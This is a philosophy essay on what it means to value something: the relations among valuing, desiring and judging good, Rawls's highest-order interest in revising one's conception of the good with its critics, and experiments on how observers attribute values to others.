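More surprisingly, someone might value a thing without judging it good. Kubala's example is Rafael, who starts out convinced that professional sport has no value. He thinks clubs pay athletes far more than their social usefulness warrants, fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and spectators are mostly wasting their time. Then he gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He watches matches in pubs, learns about the German players and discusses them with friends. When Spain scores against Germany in the final, he is frustrated and isn't ashamed of it.

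Rafael now meets all of Scheffler's conditions except the first. Kubala distinguishes two stages. In the first, Rafael has not noticed what has happened to him and has formed no new opinion of football. In the second, he has noticed, but when asked whether following the sport is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. If we take him at his word, he values football even though he denies that it is valuable.

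One objection is that Rafael must at some level believe that football is good. Kubala replies using Audi's distinction between holding a belief and being ready to form one. Perhaps Rafael is ready to form the belief, but our only grounds for thinking so are his new feelings and habits. These explain why we attribute the belief to him, rather than being explained by it. Kubala accepts that people can be wrong about their own beliefs, but he sees no reason to insist that Rafael has a hidden one unless we have already decided that valuing requires it.

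Rafael might instead value only the excitement of the tournament, which he does think is good because it brings people together. But if he keeps following matches after the tournament and is still upset when his team loses, the excitement was not the only thing he valued. Kubala adds that even during the tournament, Rafael's emotions are about the matches and their results, not the atmosphere in the pub.

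One might object that Rafael values football only as a way to relax. Kubala answers this objection with the example of a trashy television show. If we valued something only as a means, we would give it up without any sense of loss once we could get the same benefits elsewhere. But a devoted viewer may be sad when her show ends, even if she knows of ten others that would relax her just as well. In *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) argues that when we value something for the sake of something else, we adopt certain reasons because we want it to contribute to that other thing. So if Ana valued nursing only for the wages, her reasons for keeping the job would depend on her wanting it to keep paying her.

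Kubala also considers whether such things have merely personal value, like a tattered childhood doll. He thinks not, because only the owner can have that relationship to the doll, whereas anyone could become attached to the show. But something can be good *for* a person without being unique to her, as regular sleep is. Rafael may deny that football is a worthy pursuit and still think that his summer went better for it. If so, he does judge the part that football plays in his life to be good, and such a judgment may well belong in a conception of the good.

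Still, Rafael may not have to believe even that football improves his life. He may never have considered whether it does, and if he did, he might be unsure. Scheffler doesn't seem to insist on the belief condition. Jahn and Beck note his remark that readers who find it redundant can drop it and keep the other three. Experiments could test whether ordinary speakers would agree that Rafael values football. Some experiments use characters like Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave to escape while believing that it is wrong.

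### Valuing as a sentiment

If Kubala is right, a theory of valuing should start from the emotions. Rossi et al. do this by identifying valuing with having a sentiment, which is a lasting disposition to feel and act in certain ways rather than a passing emotion. Love is the usual example. Philosophy News explains, in a discussion of sentimental objects, that someone who loves her brother tends to be happy when he is around, anxious when he is in trouble and willing to help him even when it is inconvenient.

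Rossi et al. reject theories that identify valuing with a desire, a second-order desire, a belief that something is valuable, or some combination of these. They also deny that valuing is always the same feeling, such as caring. They argue that there are as many ways of valuing things as there are types of sentiment. If Ana loves her brother, respects her patients and admires the choir's conductor, she values all of them, but in different ways.

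Their theory complicates any attempt to rank a person's values by importance. If loving and respecting are different attitudes, there may be no single scale for comparing how much Ana values in each case. She could still put her brother first when she had to choose, but that order would come from her choices and her sense of what she owes to whom, and would not simply measure how much she values each.

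### Barak's depression

Jahn and Beck ask what we should conclude when someone loses the feelings and habits that go with valuing something but still says they value it. In one example, Barak has long been a good partner to Abby. He works through their quarrels, shares her joys and disappointments and takes her needs seriously. Then trouble at work and poor health wear him down, and he becomes severely depressed. He no longer responds to what happens in her life and lacks the strength to take her needs into account. If asked, he would still sincerely say that he values the relationship.

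On what Jahn and Beck call the surface account, valuing something is simply having enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. Barak has lost almost all of them, so on this account he no longer values the relationship. On the layer account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents something as valuable, and the dispositions are its usual effects. Barak may still have that state, and his sincere claim to value the relationship is evidence that he does.

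Jahn and Beck discuss a third possibility in a footnote, that the depression may only mask Barak's dispositions. If a drug cured him tomorrow and all his old concern returned at once, it would be natural to say that he had valued the relationship throughout. They answer that we can distinguish a disposition to respond to Abby from a disposition to respond to her *when not depressed*. Barak has lost the first and kept the second, and people disagree about which of them valuing requires. This disagreement has practical consequences for patients, since the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that people with dementia can go on valuing things.

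Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts. They think the choice depends partly on what we want the concept of valuing for. A cognitive scientist may prefer the layer account because it could explain behaviour more deeply. The surface account encourages self-examination, because a person can't establish that she values something just by saying so. But someone who adopts it for this reason may examine herself and find that she doesn't value self-examination, and then she loses her reason for adopting it.

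Schwitzgebel brings the attitudes closer together than the surface account does. In *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), he imagines aliens whose whole way of living shows that they believe gold to be more valuable than molybdenum. He argues that the same way of living makes it true that they value gold more, and desiring it more involves almost the same dispositions. On this view, valuing something, wanting it and believing it good differ mainly in emphasis. This seems right for most of what people care about, and it explains why we rarely distinguish the three. In the cases of the sagas and Rafael's football, a person has some of the dispositions but lacks others, and Schwitzgebel can say that the person has each attitude only in part.

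### Whether we want things only as good

Most of the accounts so far allow that we can want something without thinking it good. This is impossible according to "the guise of the good", a thesis with defenders from Aquinas to the present. In its strongest form, the thesis is that whatever we desire, we desire as good. If this meant that we judge everything we desire to be good, we could learn what Ana thinks good just by finding out what she wants.

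People can usually see a point in what they do, which gives the thesis some support. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (Boswell, 2018) begins with a man called Dave, who one night knelt in the street in front of an approaching car, which stopped just in time. Dave did not recall being depressed, and twenty-five years later he still had no idea why he had done it. He does not seem to have acted for a reason, because he could find nothing that made sense of the act. Defenders of the thesis conclude that to act for a reason is to see something good in what one is doing, and that this makes the act intelligible to the person doing it.

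But Dave also remembered that kneeling had seemed exactly what he should do. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that seeing an act as good is not enough to make it intelligible. Boswell accepts that Dave's case is good evidence for this, but replies that the person has to see some specific good in the act. Ana's early-morning cigarette meets this condition if she thinks of it as ten minutes' peace.

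The American philosopher David Velleman challenges the thesis, complaining that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square" who does nothing intentionally unless he sees some value in it. Velleman doubts that a capacity as general as agency requires such a narrow outlook. People also act out of spite, despair and perversity. A defender can usually find some good that such people are pursuing, such as the satisfaction of revenge, but if every motive counts as the pursuit of some good, we learn little from the thesis about what they think. Watson's squash player is a more direct counterexample to the claim about desire, because he wants to injure his opponent and sees nothing in favour of it.

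Boswell defends a weaker thesis, which applies only when someone acts for a reason. It is therefore compatible with the squash player, provided that he does not act on his desire. "Good" here means only that something seems to count in favour of the act. Even then, it may not follow that the person *judges* the act good. On one version, motivation presents its object as good much as belief presents its content as true, without containing any thought about goodness. On another, which Boswell prefers, motivation involves a belief or something like a perception that the act is good. Critics of the second version object that animals and small children have desires but seem to lack the concept of goodness. Boswell hopes to answer them by allowing that one can represent something as good without having the concept.

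We can infer Ana's judgments from her wants only if wanting something involves believing that it is good. If wanting is more like perceiving, something can look good to her without her believing that it is, just as a straight stick can look bent in water when we know it is straight. At four in the morning, a cigarette may look good to her even though she judges that there is nothing good about smoking it.

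### Desire and the probability of goodness

Lewis also examined the "Desire-as-Belief" thesis. As *Desire Expectation Invariance* states it, a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. Lewis thought that this contradicts standard decision theory, in which how much we desire something is an average of how good its possible outcomes would be, weighted by how likely each is if the thing comes about.

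To see the difficulty, suppose Ana might accept a promotion, and accepting it is either good (1) or not good (0). She thinks it is 50 per cent likely that she will accept and 50 per cent likely that accepting would be good, and she treats the two as unrelated. The four combinations are then equally likely, and Desire-as-Belief sets her desire to accept at 1/2.

Now suppose she learns only that at least one of two things is true: she will accept, or accepting would be good. This rules out one of the four combinations, the one in which she refuses and accepting would not have been good. Accepting is good in two of the remaining three, so the probability that it is good has risen to 2/3. According to Desire-as-Belief, her desire to accept should rise to 2/3 as well. But in standard decision theory her desire depends only on the two combinations in which she accepts. Both remain and are still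 equally likely, so her desire should stay at 1/2, which contradicts Desire-as-Belief.

The argument assumes Invariance, roughly the claim that how desirable something is doesn't depend on how likely it is to happen. *Desire Expectation Invariance* drops this assumption and still refutes every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness. Versions that have many levels and link desire to the *expected* amount of goodness are consistent with decision theory, as long as the contents of propositions about value are not fixed. Other critics think Lewis chose the wrong target. *Absolute value as belief* (2010) agrees with Ruth Weintraub that nobody sensible who thinks beliefs about the good can motivate us would accept his formulation.

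Lewis's result is a good reason not to treat the strength of someone's desire as a measure of how confident she is that its object is good, though it doesn't show that wanting and judging good are unrelated. The result applies to perfectly rational people, and real people's desires also vary with hunger, habit and time of day.

### From Ana's conception to her values and wants

Ana may not value everything in her conception of the good. We can say that she values her final ends and attachments, because she is already invested in them. But a conviction about what makes a life worthwhile may be only a judgment, like her admiration for scholarship. We also shouldn't expect her to endorse in words everything that she values.

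What we can infer about a person's wants from what they value also depends on the time. Ana values singing all year round, but after a double shift she may want only to go to bed. We can expect her to want to sing often and to act on it sometimes, but we can't infer that she wants to sing at any particular moment.

In the table, "No" means that the account gives us no guarantee, although the conclusion may still be true of a particular person.

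| Account | If she values it, does she judge it good? | If she judges it good, does she value it? | If she values it, does she want it? | If she judges it good, does she want it? | If she wants it, does she value it? | If she wants it, does she judge it good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson in 1975: thinking it good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frankfurt, if values are second-order volitions | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
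| Lewis: desiring to desire it | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Smith: believing it valuable | Yes | Yes | If she is rational | If she is rational | No | No |
| Scheffler: belief, emotions and reasons | Yes | No | Usually | No | No | No |
| Kubala: emotions and reasons, without the belief | No | No | Usually | No | No | No |
| Rossi et al.: having a sentiment towards it | No | No | Depends on the sentiment | No | No | No |
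| *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good*: nearly the same dispositions | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Guise of the good, in the version with a belief | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, at least when she acts on it for a reason |

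## Having an interest in a capacity without valuing it

Ana has an interest in her kidneys, even though she never thinks about them, because if they failed she would lose her job and most of her evenings with the choir. People can have an interest in an ability in the same sense: having or using it would serve them, whether or not they care about it.

Rawls holds that every citizen has an interest in the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. He calls this a highest-order interest because it governs the citizen's other interests, and much of his case for individual liberty depends on it. His argument doesn't show that everyone values being able to choose and rethink how to live, though a reader could easily think it does.

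### Why Rawls needed the interest

Rawls asks us to imagine people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". These "parties" each represent a citizen, but they don't know the citizen's class, talents, religion or aims. Rawls argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and association. The second limits inequalities of wealth and position. If the two conflict, the first takes priority.

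In 1973, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that Rawls hadn't properly explained why the parties would refuse to give up some liberty for more wealth. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), Rawls accepts the criticism and answers it by saying more about the citizens whom the parties represent. He had begun to describe these citizens in *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), where he says they have highest-order interests in developing and exercising their two moral powers, the capacity for a conception of the good and the sense of justice. Whenever these interests are at stake, they govern what citizens do. Citizens also have a lower-ranked interest in advancing the conception of the good they now hold.

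The parties therefore know something useful even behind the veil. They can't tell whether a citizen is a monk or a gambler, but they know that she has ends and that she can change them. In the 1981 lecture, Rawls gives three reasons why they would insist on freedom of conscience:

- Citizens already hold religious and moral convictions that they will not bargain away. A party who gambled that his citizen belonged to the majority religion would show that he didn't know what a religious conviction was.
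- Nobody has a guarantee that her present way of life is the most rational one for her. She needs to be able to revise it, and she can't learn to do that without the freedom to make mistakes.
- Some people want more than true beliefs and good ends. They also want to have reasoned their way to them, so that the life they lead is, in John Stuart Mill's phrase, "our own".

Only the last two reasons involve the capacity to revise. The reason about existing convictions would still apply in a society where nobody ever changed their mind.

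Rawls also uses this interest to decide which liberties are basic. He includes a right to personal property, because people need some material independence and self-respect to develop their moral powers. He leaves out a right to own factories and a right to share in controlling them, because he thinks neither is necessary for that purpose.

### Primary goods and the lives they suit

Citizens need primary goods both to exercise their moral powers and to pursue their ends. Rawls lists five kinds: the basic liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of offices and positions, income and wealth, and the "social bases of self-respect", which are the features of institutions that give citizens a lively sense of their own worth. Ana's wages pay for her brother's prescriptions and the bus to rehearsal. Her freedom to change jobs would matter if she decided to leave nursing.

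In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls contrasts his approach with a utilitarian one, common in economics, in which all rational people pursue a single common good. Rawls compares citizens' shares of primary goods, so he doesn't have to measure Ana's satisfaction against anyone else's.

Two critics had already objected, in the same year as Hart, that primary goods suit some people better than others. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that they help with many plans of life, but are much less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. A stamp collector can do a great deal with a salary and a free weekend, but someone whose ideal is a village that keeps the Sabbath together can't buy one with her share of income, and her neighbours are free not to take part. Nagel concluded that the original position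 favours an individualistic view, on which the best we can wish for people is to follow their own paths unimpeded.

In *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), Adina Schwartz questioned whether everyone has reason to want more money. She imagined a socialist with views like the young Marx's, who believes that people realise themselves through their work and that a taste for more than modest wealth would damage his life. Rawls had already argued that nobody has to accept more than he wants. But if the socialist turns down a pay rise, he may still have to live among people competing for one, which may be what he objects to.

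Rawls later agreed that some ways of life would do worse than others under his principles, but denied that this made the principles unfair. He also came to base his list of primary goods on his moral ideal of the person. In the 1981 lecture, he says that we couldn't draw up the list by surveying the ends people have in common, since there may be few or none, and that people would recognise his conception of the person as liberal. This concedes much of Nagel's point. Primary goods are probably of some use to almost anyone, but we would already have to know Ana's conception of the good to know how much use they are to her.

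### From a conception to a value in four steps

Rawls starts from an ideal of the citizen. Someone who wanted to reach a conclusion about an actual person's values might start from her own ends and argue like this:

1. She has some conception of the good.
2. Pursuing it takes certain abilities.
3. So she has an interest in those abilities.
4. So she values them.

We can grant the first step for Ana, whose conception of the good is partial but real. The second step also holds if we choose the abilities carefully. She couldn't look after her brother without being able to remember his appointments or see that a double shift would clash with one.

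The third step is sound if having an interest in something means only that it would serve Ana. In *The Value of Humanity*, Theunissen gives a deeper reason to accept this step. She argues that human beings are valuable because they can have final ends, and that this capacity matters because it enables a person to live a life that is good for her. Ana benefits from having the capacity even if she has never thought about it.

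The fourth step fails. Ana may have no emotional investment in her ability to weigh one commitment against another, and may never treat it as a source of reasons. She uses it whenever a shift and an appointment conflict, but she cares about the appointment, not the ability. She also values her brother's welfare, but it doesn't follow that she values everything his welfare depends on, such as her kidneys.

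We could repair the inference by adding the premise that whoever values an end also values what she needs to achieve it. Kant held similarly that a rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means in her power. With this premise we can conclude that a person values the ability, at least if she is rational and knows what her ends depend on, but we have shown only that she values it as a means. Suppose Ana's doctor warns her that a new migraine tablet would leave her unable to plan more than a day ahead. She would refuse it for her brother's sake. If somebody else could do the planning equally well, she might happily let them do it and take the tablet.

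To find out whether Ana values the capacity for its own sake, we would have to separate it from its results. Suppose a cousin offers to make all her larger decisions for her, and she is sure he would serve her ends at least as well as she does. She might be relieved, or she might refuse because her life is hers to run, even if she runs it badly. Only a refusal for that reason would be good evidence that she values making the decisions herself.

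Rawls gives an example of how people can have an interest in something without valuing it. He allows that in a large modern society, the political liberties may have only a minor place in most people's conceptions of the good, and that their main role may be to protect other liberties, but he still counts them as basic. A citizen who finds elections tedious therefore has a strong interest in her right to vote, even though she doesn't treasure it.

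### Pursuing ends and revising them

Even the third step supports less than it seems to. Rawls's capacity combines the abilities to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, and the argument from Ana's ends mainly supports the ability to pursue one. She has already formed her attachments. She revises her methods all the time, swapping shifts and finding new bus routes, but this is part of pursuing her ends. The ability to give up a final end is different, because she doesn't need it to care for her brother.

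She may still need the ability to revise her ends one day. Her brother could die before her, or marry and move to Canada, and she would then have to find other things to live for. These are good reasons to think the ability would serve her, but they depend on what may happen to her, and we couldn't derive them from the ends she has now.

Suppose Ruth belongs to a strict church and thinks losing her faith would be the worst thing that could happen to her. She prays not to fall into doubt and avoids books that might encourage it. To live as she believes she should, she needs a good memory for scripture and the strength to resist temptation, but not the ability to abandon her religion. She regards that ability as a danger, much as a recovering alcoholic might regard a bottle in the house.

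Given her own beliefs, Ruth may be reasonable to avoid seriously questioning her faith. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is false. If it is false, she expects that questioning would have a 50 per cent chance of showing her that it is. If it is true, she thinks questioning would still have a 10 per cent chance of leading her to abandon it, through grief or vanity. On these figures, questioning gives her a 0.5 per cent chance of leaving a false faith and a 9.9 per cent chance of leaving a true one. She therefore has reason to avoid questioning unless leaving a false faith would do her about twenty times as much good as leaving a true one would do her harm.

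So for Ruth the inference fails at the second step if we include the ability to revise. It would hold for other believers, who think that faith is worth nothing in someone who could not have refused it, and that being able to leave is part of what makes staying valuable. We can't tell which kind of believer someone is just from her having a religion.

### Kymlicka on being wrong

Ruth's calculation relies on her confidence that her faith is true. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), argues that people have an essential interest in leading a good life, which may not be the life they currently believe to be good. We sometimes want the wrong thing, and when we agonise over a marriage or a vocation, we worry about that as well as about whether we will get what we want.

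Kymlicka concludes from this that a person's life does not go better if others make her live by values she rejects, so nobody would help Ruth by forcing her out of her church. But he also concludes that she needs the freedom to examine her convictions in light of whatever information and arguments her culture can offer.

This is a better argument for an interest in revising than any based on Ruth's present ends. If her church is mistaken, she would be better off able to find out, however she feels about it now. If her church is right, the same ability could lead her to lose everything she hopes for, and Kymlicka can't rule that out without taking sides on her religion. His argument is stronger when we apply it to a whole society. Religions contradict one another, so many believers must be wrong about something important. Since legislators have no business deciding which believers are wrong,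 they have a reason to let all of them find out.

We could also learn something about Ruth's values from the argument, but only if she agreed with one of its premises. If she said, "If my religion were false, I would want to know", we could infer that she cares about its truth as well as its comfort, and she might come to see some use in being able to question it. But she could just as well say that she would rather not know. Kymlicka's claim about her interest would then be just as plausible, but it would give us no reason to think that she valued the ability to question her religion.

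### Sandel on the self and its ends

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), the American political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the idea of people revising their ends. He argues that Rawls assumes a self that exists prior to its ends and can stand back from any of them. Sandel thinks that some loyalties are part of who we are, and that we discover them by reflecting on ourselves rather than choosing them from a range of options. If he is right about Ruth, she can't simply use the capacity to revise for her own benefit, because the woman who came out of the church would not be quite the same person who went in.

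Taken literally, this is hard to believe. The woman who had left the faith would remember Ruth's baptism and owe Ruth's mortgage. She might be grateful for the change or regret it, and neither feeling would make sense unless the change had happened to her. More plausibly, Ruth can't imagine a life without her faith that she would recognise as hers, and losing it would be a kind of ruin. But she could still have the ability to leave, since people can be able to do things that would ruin them.

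Kymlicka replies that liberals need only claim that no end is exempt from re-examination. This doesn't require a self without any ends, because we can re-examine one end while relying on others. Ruth might begin to doubt her church's teaching on divorce because she loves her sister, who is divorced. Kymlicka also observes that Sandel allows people to redraw the boundaries of their identities, which leaves the two sides much closer than they first appear.

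Rawls also objected to the detached self, complaining in the 1982 essay that the utilitarian approach reduces people to "bare persons", who would give up any attachment or loyalty for a life with more overall satisfaction. He thought such people would have no real character. Ana would not give up her brother for one who brought her more satisfaction, and if we assumed she would in a theory of justice, we could hardly claim to take her ends seriously.

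### Public identity

Rawls answered Sandel in 1985 by narrowing his claim. Reasoning behind the veil of ignorance, he says, no more commits us to a view of the self than playing Monopoly makes us landlords. He then distinguishes a person's public identity from how she sees herself in her own life. As citizens, people count as able to revise their conceptions of the good, and their legal rights don't depend on which conception they hold. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus, his ends and character changed profoundly, but he was the same person for the purposes of basic law.

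Rawls allows that, outside politics, people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from their faith or family, and may even think they *should* not stand back and evaluate such attachments. Ruth can therefore accept his account of citizens without changing her mind about doubt. She only has to agree that if a member of her church leaves, the courts will not take away his house or his vote.

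Kymlicka doubts that someone like Ruth has any reason to agree to this. In *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance* (1992), he points to the Ottoman Empire, which let Muslims, Christians and Jews largely govern their own religious affairs. This was toleration between groups without much freedom for individuals, since each community could restrict dissent among its members. If Ruth wants protection for her faith and thinks leaving it is a catastrophe, the Ottoman arrangement may suit her better than Rawls's.

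Rawls could partly answer this without mentioning revision. A heretic in Ruth's church already has convictions, and he will not bargain them away any more than Ruth will. The argument from existing convictions therefore protects him once he has changed his mind, but it doesn't protect the process that led him there, such as using a library, having an awkward conversation, or reading a book his parents would have burned. Rawls needs the interest in revising to protect people who have not yet changed their minds and may never do so.

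The public and private sides are also hard to keep apart in schools. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) says children should learn about their constitutional rights, so that they know, for example, that leaving their religion is not a crime. He wants schools to teach no more than citizenship requires, and opposes teaching autonomy as an ideal for the whole of life. But when a girl in Ruth's church learns that she may leave, she learns something Ruth might have preferred her not to think about. Rawls admits that such lessons may have this effect, and thinks we have to accept it, often with regret.

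### What the political assumption supports

The highest-order interest is an assumption about citizens rather than a finding, as is the claim that every citizen has a conception of the good. Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, makes a related complaint about the 1980 lectures. As she reads them, each party wants to develop and exercise her sense of justice more than anything else. A party with this desire must already have some idea of what justice is, and it would be strange if that idea did not influence her choice of principles. Piper concludes that Rawls comes close to rigging the procedure to give the result he wants.

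The 1981 lecture avoids some of this difficulty because Rawls lets the parties count the sense of justice only as a means to each citizen's good. But they may count the capacity for a conception of the good both as a means to a citizen's good and as part of it. The parties protect people's freedom to rethink their lives partly because Rawls has described citizens as people who may want to do so.

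Calling the assumption political doesn't make it morally neutral. Sandel's review of Rawls's book, also called *Political Liberalism*, compares Rawls's approach with that of Stephen Douglas, Abraham Lincoln's opponent, who wanted politicians to set aside the morality of slavery for the sake of agreement. Sandel doubts that Rawls can condemn slavery without relying on the kind of moral view he wants to keep out of politics. Rawls can reply that his conception of citizens as free and equal already excludes slavery. But Rawls himself says this conception is a moral one, and people who reject it will want reasons for it.

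Butcher argues in *Justice and the Good* (2023) that we can't decide which liberties deserve constitutional protection without asking what liberty is good for. That requires views about the good life, which Rawls tries to leave out. Rawls's treatment of property seems to support Butcher's argument. Someone who thought that people flourish by running their own businesses, or by managing a workshop together, would probably list different basic liberties than Rawls does.

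The assumption still supports a good deal as a moral claim about how the law should treat people. A legislator who accepts it has reason to forbid punishment for apostasy, keep libraries open and let nurses retrain, without asking whether each citizen cares about revising her ends. Ana has the same claim to these freedoms as someone who reconsiders her whole life every year. Rawls says that many people take their ends on faith or from custom. They keep all their liberties, and he says that in the liberal view they are not open to criticism for taking their ends this way.

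But we can't infer what anyone values from a claim about all citizens. Suppose a social worker reasoned that all citizens have a highest-order interest in being able to revise their beliefs, and so wrote in Ruth's file that she values this ability. The entry would be false. The same entry in Ana's file might be true, but the social worker would have to find that out from Ana, perhaps by asking what she would say to her cousin.

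## Experiments on how people attribute values to others

A social worker who wants to know what Ana values has to interpret what Ana says and does. Experiments suggest that the social worker's own moral views affect this interpretation. When someone is conflicted, observers tend to say that she values whichever side of the conflict they themselves think is good.

### Jim, George and Susan

The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe and his colleague Erica Roedder reported the effect in *The ordinary concept of valuing* (2009). They wrote a pair of stories about a man whose considered beliefs conflict with his urges. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reprints the stories, in which the man is named Jim.

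In one story, Jim lives among people who are extremely racist, and he thinks they are more or less right. He believes he ought to advance the interests of his own race at the expense of others. But he sometimes feels a pull the other way, and sometimes he acts on it and ends up fostering racial equality. He wishes he could stop feeling this way. In the other story, Jim and the people around him believe in racial equality, but he feels a pull towards discrimination and wishes he didn't.

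Most people who read about the racist Jim said that he values racial equality, despite what he believes. Those who read about the egalitarian Jim tended to deny that he values discrimination.

Philosophers' theories of valuing don't predict this difference. In both stories, Jim doesn't believe that what he is drawn to is valuable, and he wants to be rid of the desire for it, so he doesn't value it on Smith's theory or Lewis's. If being drawn to something were enough for valuing it, he would value discrimination in one story and equality in the other.

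The stories do differ in more than their moral content. Jim agrees with the people around him in both, so a reader would be guessing if she supposed that people absorb racism under pressure from their neighbours but can reach egalitarian beliefs by thinking for themselves. That guess would still give her a reason to discount the racist Jim's beliefs that doesn't apply to the egalitarian Jim.

In another study, Knobe and Roedder kept the story the same and varied the readers. Kauppinen describes the study in *Lovers of the Good* (2006), his comments on an early draft of their paper. Susan had a religious upbringing and became an atheist at college. She now thinks premarital sex is acceptable and wants to sleep with her fiancé, but she feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. Members of a Mormon Bible study group thought it good to refrain from premarital sex and said that Susan valued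 refraining. People in a Manhattan park thought refraining neither good nor bad and did not attribute this value to her.

The Susan study more closely resembles a disagreement between two people about a neighbour. But Knobe and Roedder couldn't randomly assign participants to be Mormon or not, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* points out, it is harder to infer causes without random assignment. The Mormons may have known more women like Susan, and they may have been right about those women.

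### Liberals, conservatives and the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied a related idea, the "true self", or who someone really is deep down. They found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they think is morally good than in behaviour they think is bad.

In their third study, some participants read about a man who felt strong distaste for anyone who engaged in homosexual behaviour, but who concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desired to sleep with other men, but who concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Both groups said whether the man's *belief* was part of his true self. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of the true self but not the disapproving one, and conservatives tended to do the reverse.

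Each side saw the man's true self in whichever of his attitudes it shared. If people identified the true self with reflection, as many philosophers have, they would have counted his belief as part of it in both cases, and if they identified it with passion, as some novelists and poets have, they would have counted the belief in neither.

But a judgment about someone's true self differs from a judgment about what he values. A conservative could say that the accepting belief lies outside the man's true self and still agree that the man values tolerance.

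### Five experiments

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe tried to connect the two judgments. In their first experiment, each of 54 undergraduates read one of the stories about Jim and rated how far they agreed that he "actually values" racial equality or racial discrimination, whichever he was drawn to. They then rated whether his feelings, his beliefs and his true self drew him towards it. The scale ran from 1 for strong agreement to 9 for strong disagreement, so lower averages mean more agreement.

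| Statement | Jim is drawn to equality | Jim is drawn to discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| He actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The gap in the ratings of valuing is large, at more than two points, or slightly over one standard deviation. But on average the students only barely agreed that Jim valued equality, though they were much clearer that he didn't value discrimination.

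Participants' ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the stories, but their ratings of his true self did. Newman and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one difference could explain another. Of the three ratings, only those of the true self accounted for a significant part of the gap in valuing (95 per cent confidence interval −1.64 to −0.12). This fits their hypothesis that people count an attitude as one of Jim's values if they think it belongs to his true self, and that they think so more readily if the attitude is good.

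However, the analysis can't establish which judgment influenced the other. The students answered the question about valuing first, so someone who had just denied that Jim values discrimination might have said that his true self was against it to be consistent.

The next three experiments applied the same method to other judgments:

- **Happiness.** The researchers asked 161 adults about people who feel good nearly every day and are satisfied with their lives. Participants rated them happier if they lived well, like a devoted mother, than if they lived badly, like a woman who drops old friends to chase celebrities (6.25 against 5.21 on a seven-point scale).
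- **Weakness of will.** Another 139 adults read stories such as one about an assassin. If he resolves to quit and then kills for money, he seems weak-willed. If he resolves to go on killing and his conscience gets the better of him, he mostly doesn't (5.73 against 2.74 out of 9).
- **Praise and blame.** Among 327 adults, uncontrollable anger reduced the blame for actions like smashing a car window, but uncontrollable sympathy did not significantly reduce the praise for actions like giving away a jacket. The difference between the two patterns fell just short of statistical significance.

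In each case, judgments about the true self again accounted for part of the pattern.

The fifth experiment is the most important, because it changed people's beliefs about the true self directly. Before reading one of the earlier stories, 570 adults were told about its main character, John. Half read that he was good at his core, and half that he was evil at his core. In the story about valuing, John believed in equality but felt an unwanted pull towards discrimination. If beliefs about the true self drive attributions of valuing, people should be more likely to say that John values discrimination if they were told he was evil.

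The results went in the predicted direction for all four kinds of judgment, and the overall effect was unlikely to be chance (p = .003). The effect was 0.53 standard deviations for happiness and 0.35 for blame, but only 0.16 for weakness of will and 0.10 for valuing. With about seventy people in each group, we can't tell a difference of 0.10 from no difference.

But the descriptions of John had shifted people's ratings of his true self by about four points on a seven-point scale. If such ratings explained most of the gap between the two Jims, a shift that large should have had a larger effect. Newman and colleagues suggest that people may suspect some good even in an evil man, as *Star Wars* audiences come to with Darth Vader. That may be part of the explanation, although these participants had just rated John as close to fundamentally evil. The experiment supports a link between the true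 self and happiness better than one between the true self and valuing.

### A moral criterion, or a way of interpreting people

In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe distinguishes two basic ways to explain such effects. Either moral considerations are part of our ability to understand other minds, or that ability doesn't involve them and something else interferes with it.

Knobe and Roedder proposed an explanation of the second kind. On their view, when we decide whether someone values a thing, we weigh several considerations, such as whether she believes it is good, whether it motivates her, whether she feels guilty when she fails to promote it, and whether she wants to want it. None of these is necessary or sufficient. They added another consideration, which is whether the thing really is good. This makes moral goodness part of the ordinary concept of valuing, so someone who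 says that Jim values equality is partly evaluating equality.

Kauppinen accepts that we attribute values more readily when we share them, but denies that this reveals anything about the concept of valuing. A doctor may diagnose flu more readily in January because so many people have it then. The season affects her diagnosis, but only a virus in the patient would make it true. Similarly, our own morals may influence what we conclude about Jim, even though we think only facts about Jim could make the conclusion true.

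Kauppinen explains the influence with the principle of charity, which he takes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. To understand someone at all, we have to assume that she is mostly consistent, mostly right about the world, and "a lover of the good". When her attitudes conflict, we fill in unknown parts of her life in the way that makes her most reasonable. We imagine that the racist Jim has met people of other races and felt sympathy for them, and that he is beginning to doubt what his neighbours taught him. We find it harder to imagine a decent origin for the egalitarian Jim's urges, so we treat them as a glitch.

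Charity has limits, since people readily attribute monstrous values to Hitler when all the evidence points that way. This doesn't count against a moral criterion, because Knobe and Roedder regard goodness as only one consideration among several, and a weak one. Both explanations predict that our moral views will most affect the values we attribute to people when the rest of the evidence is mixed.

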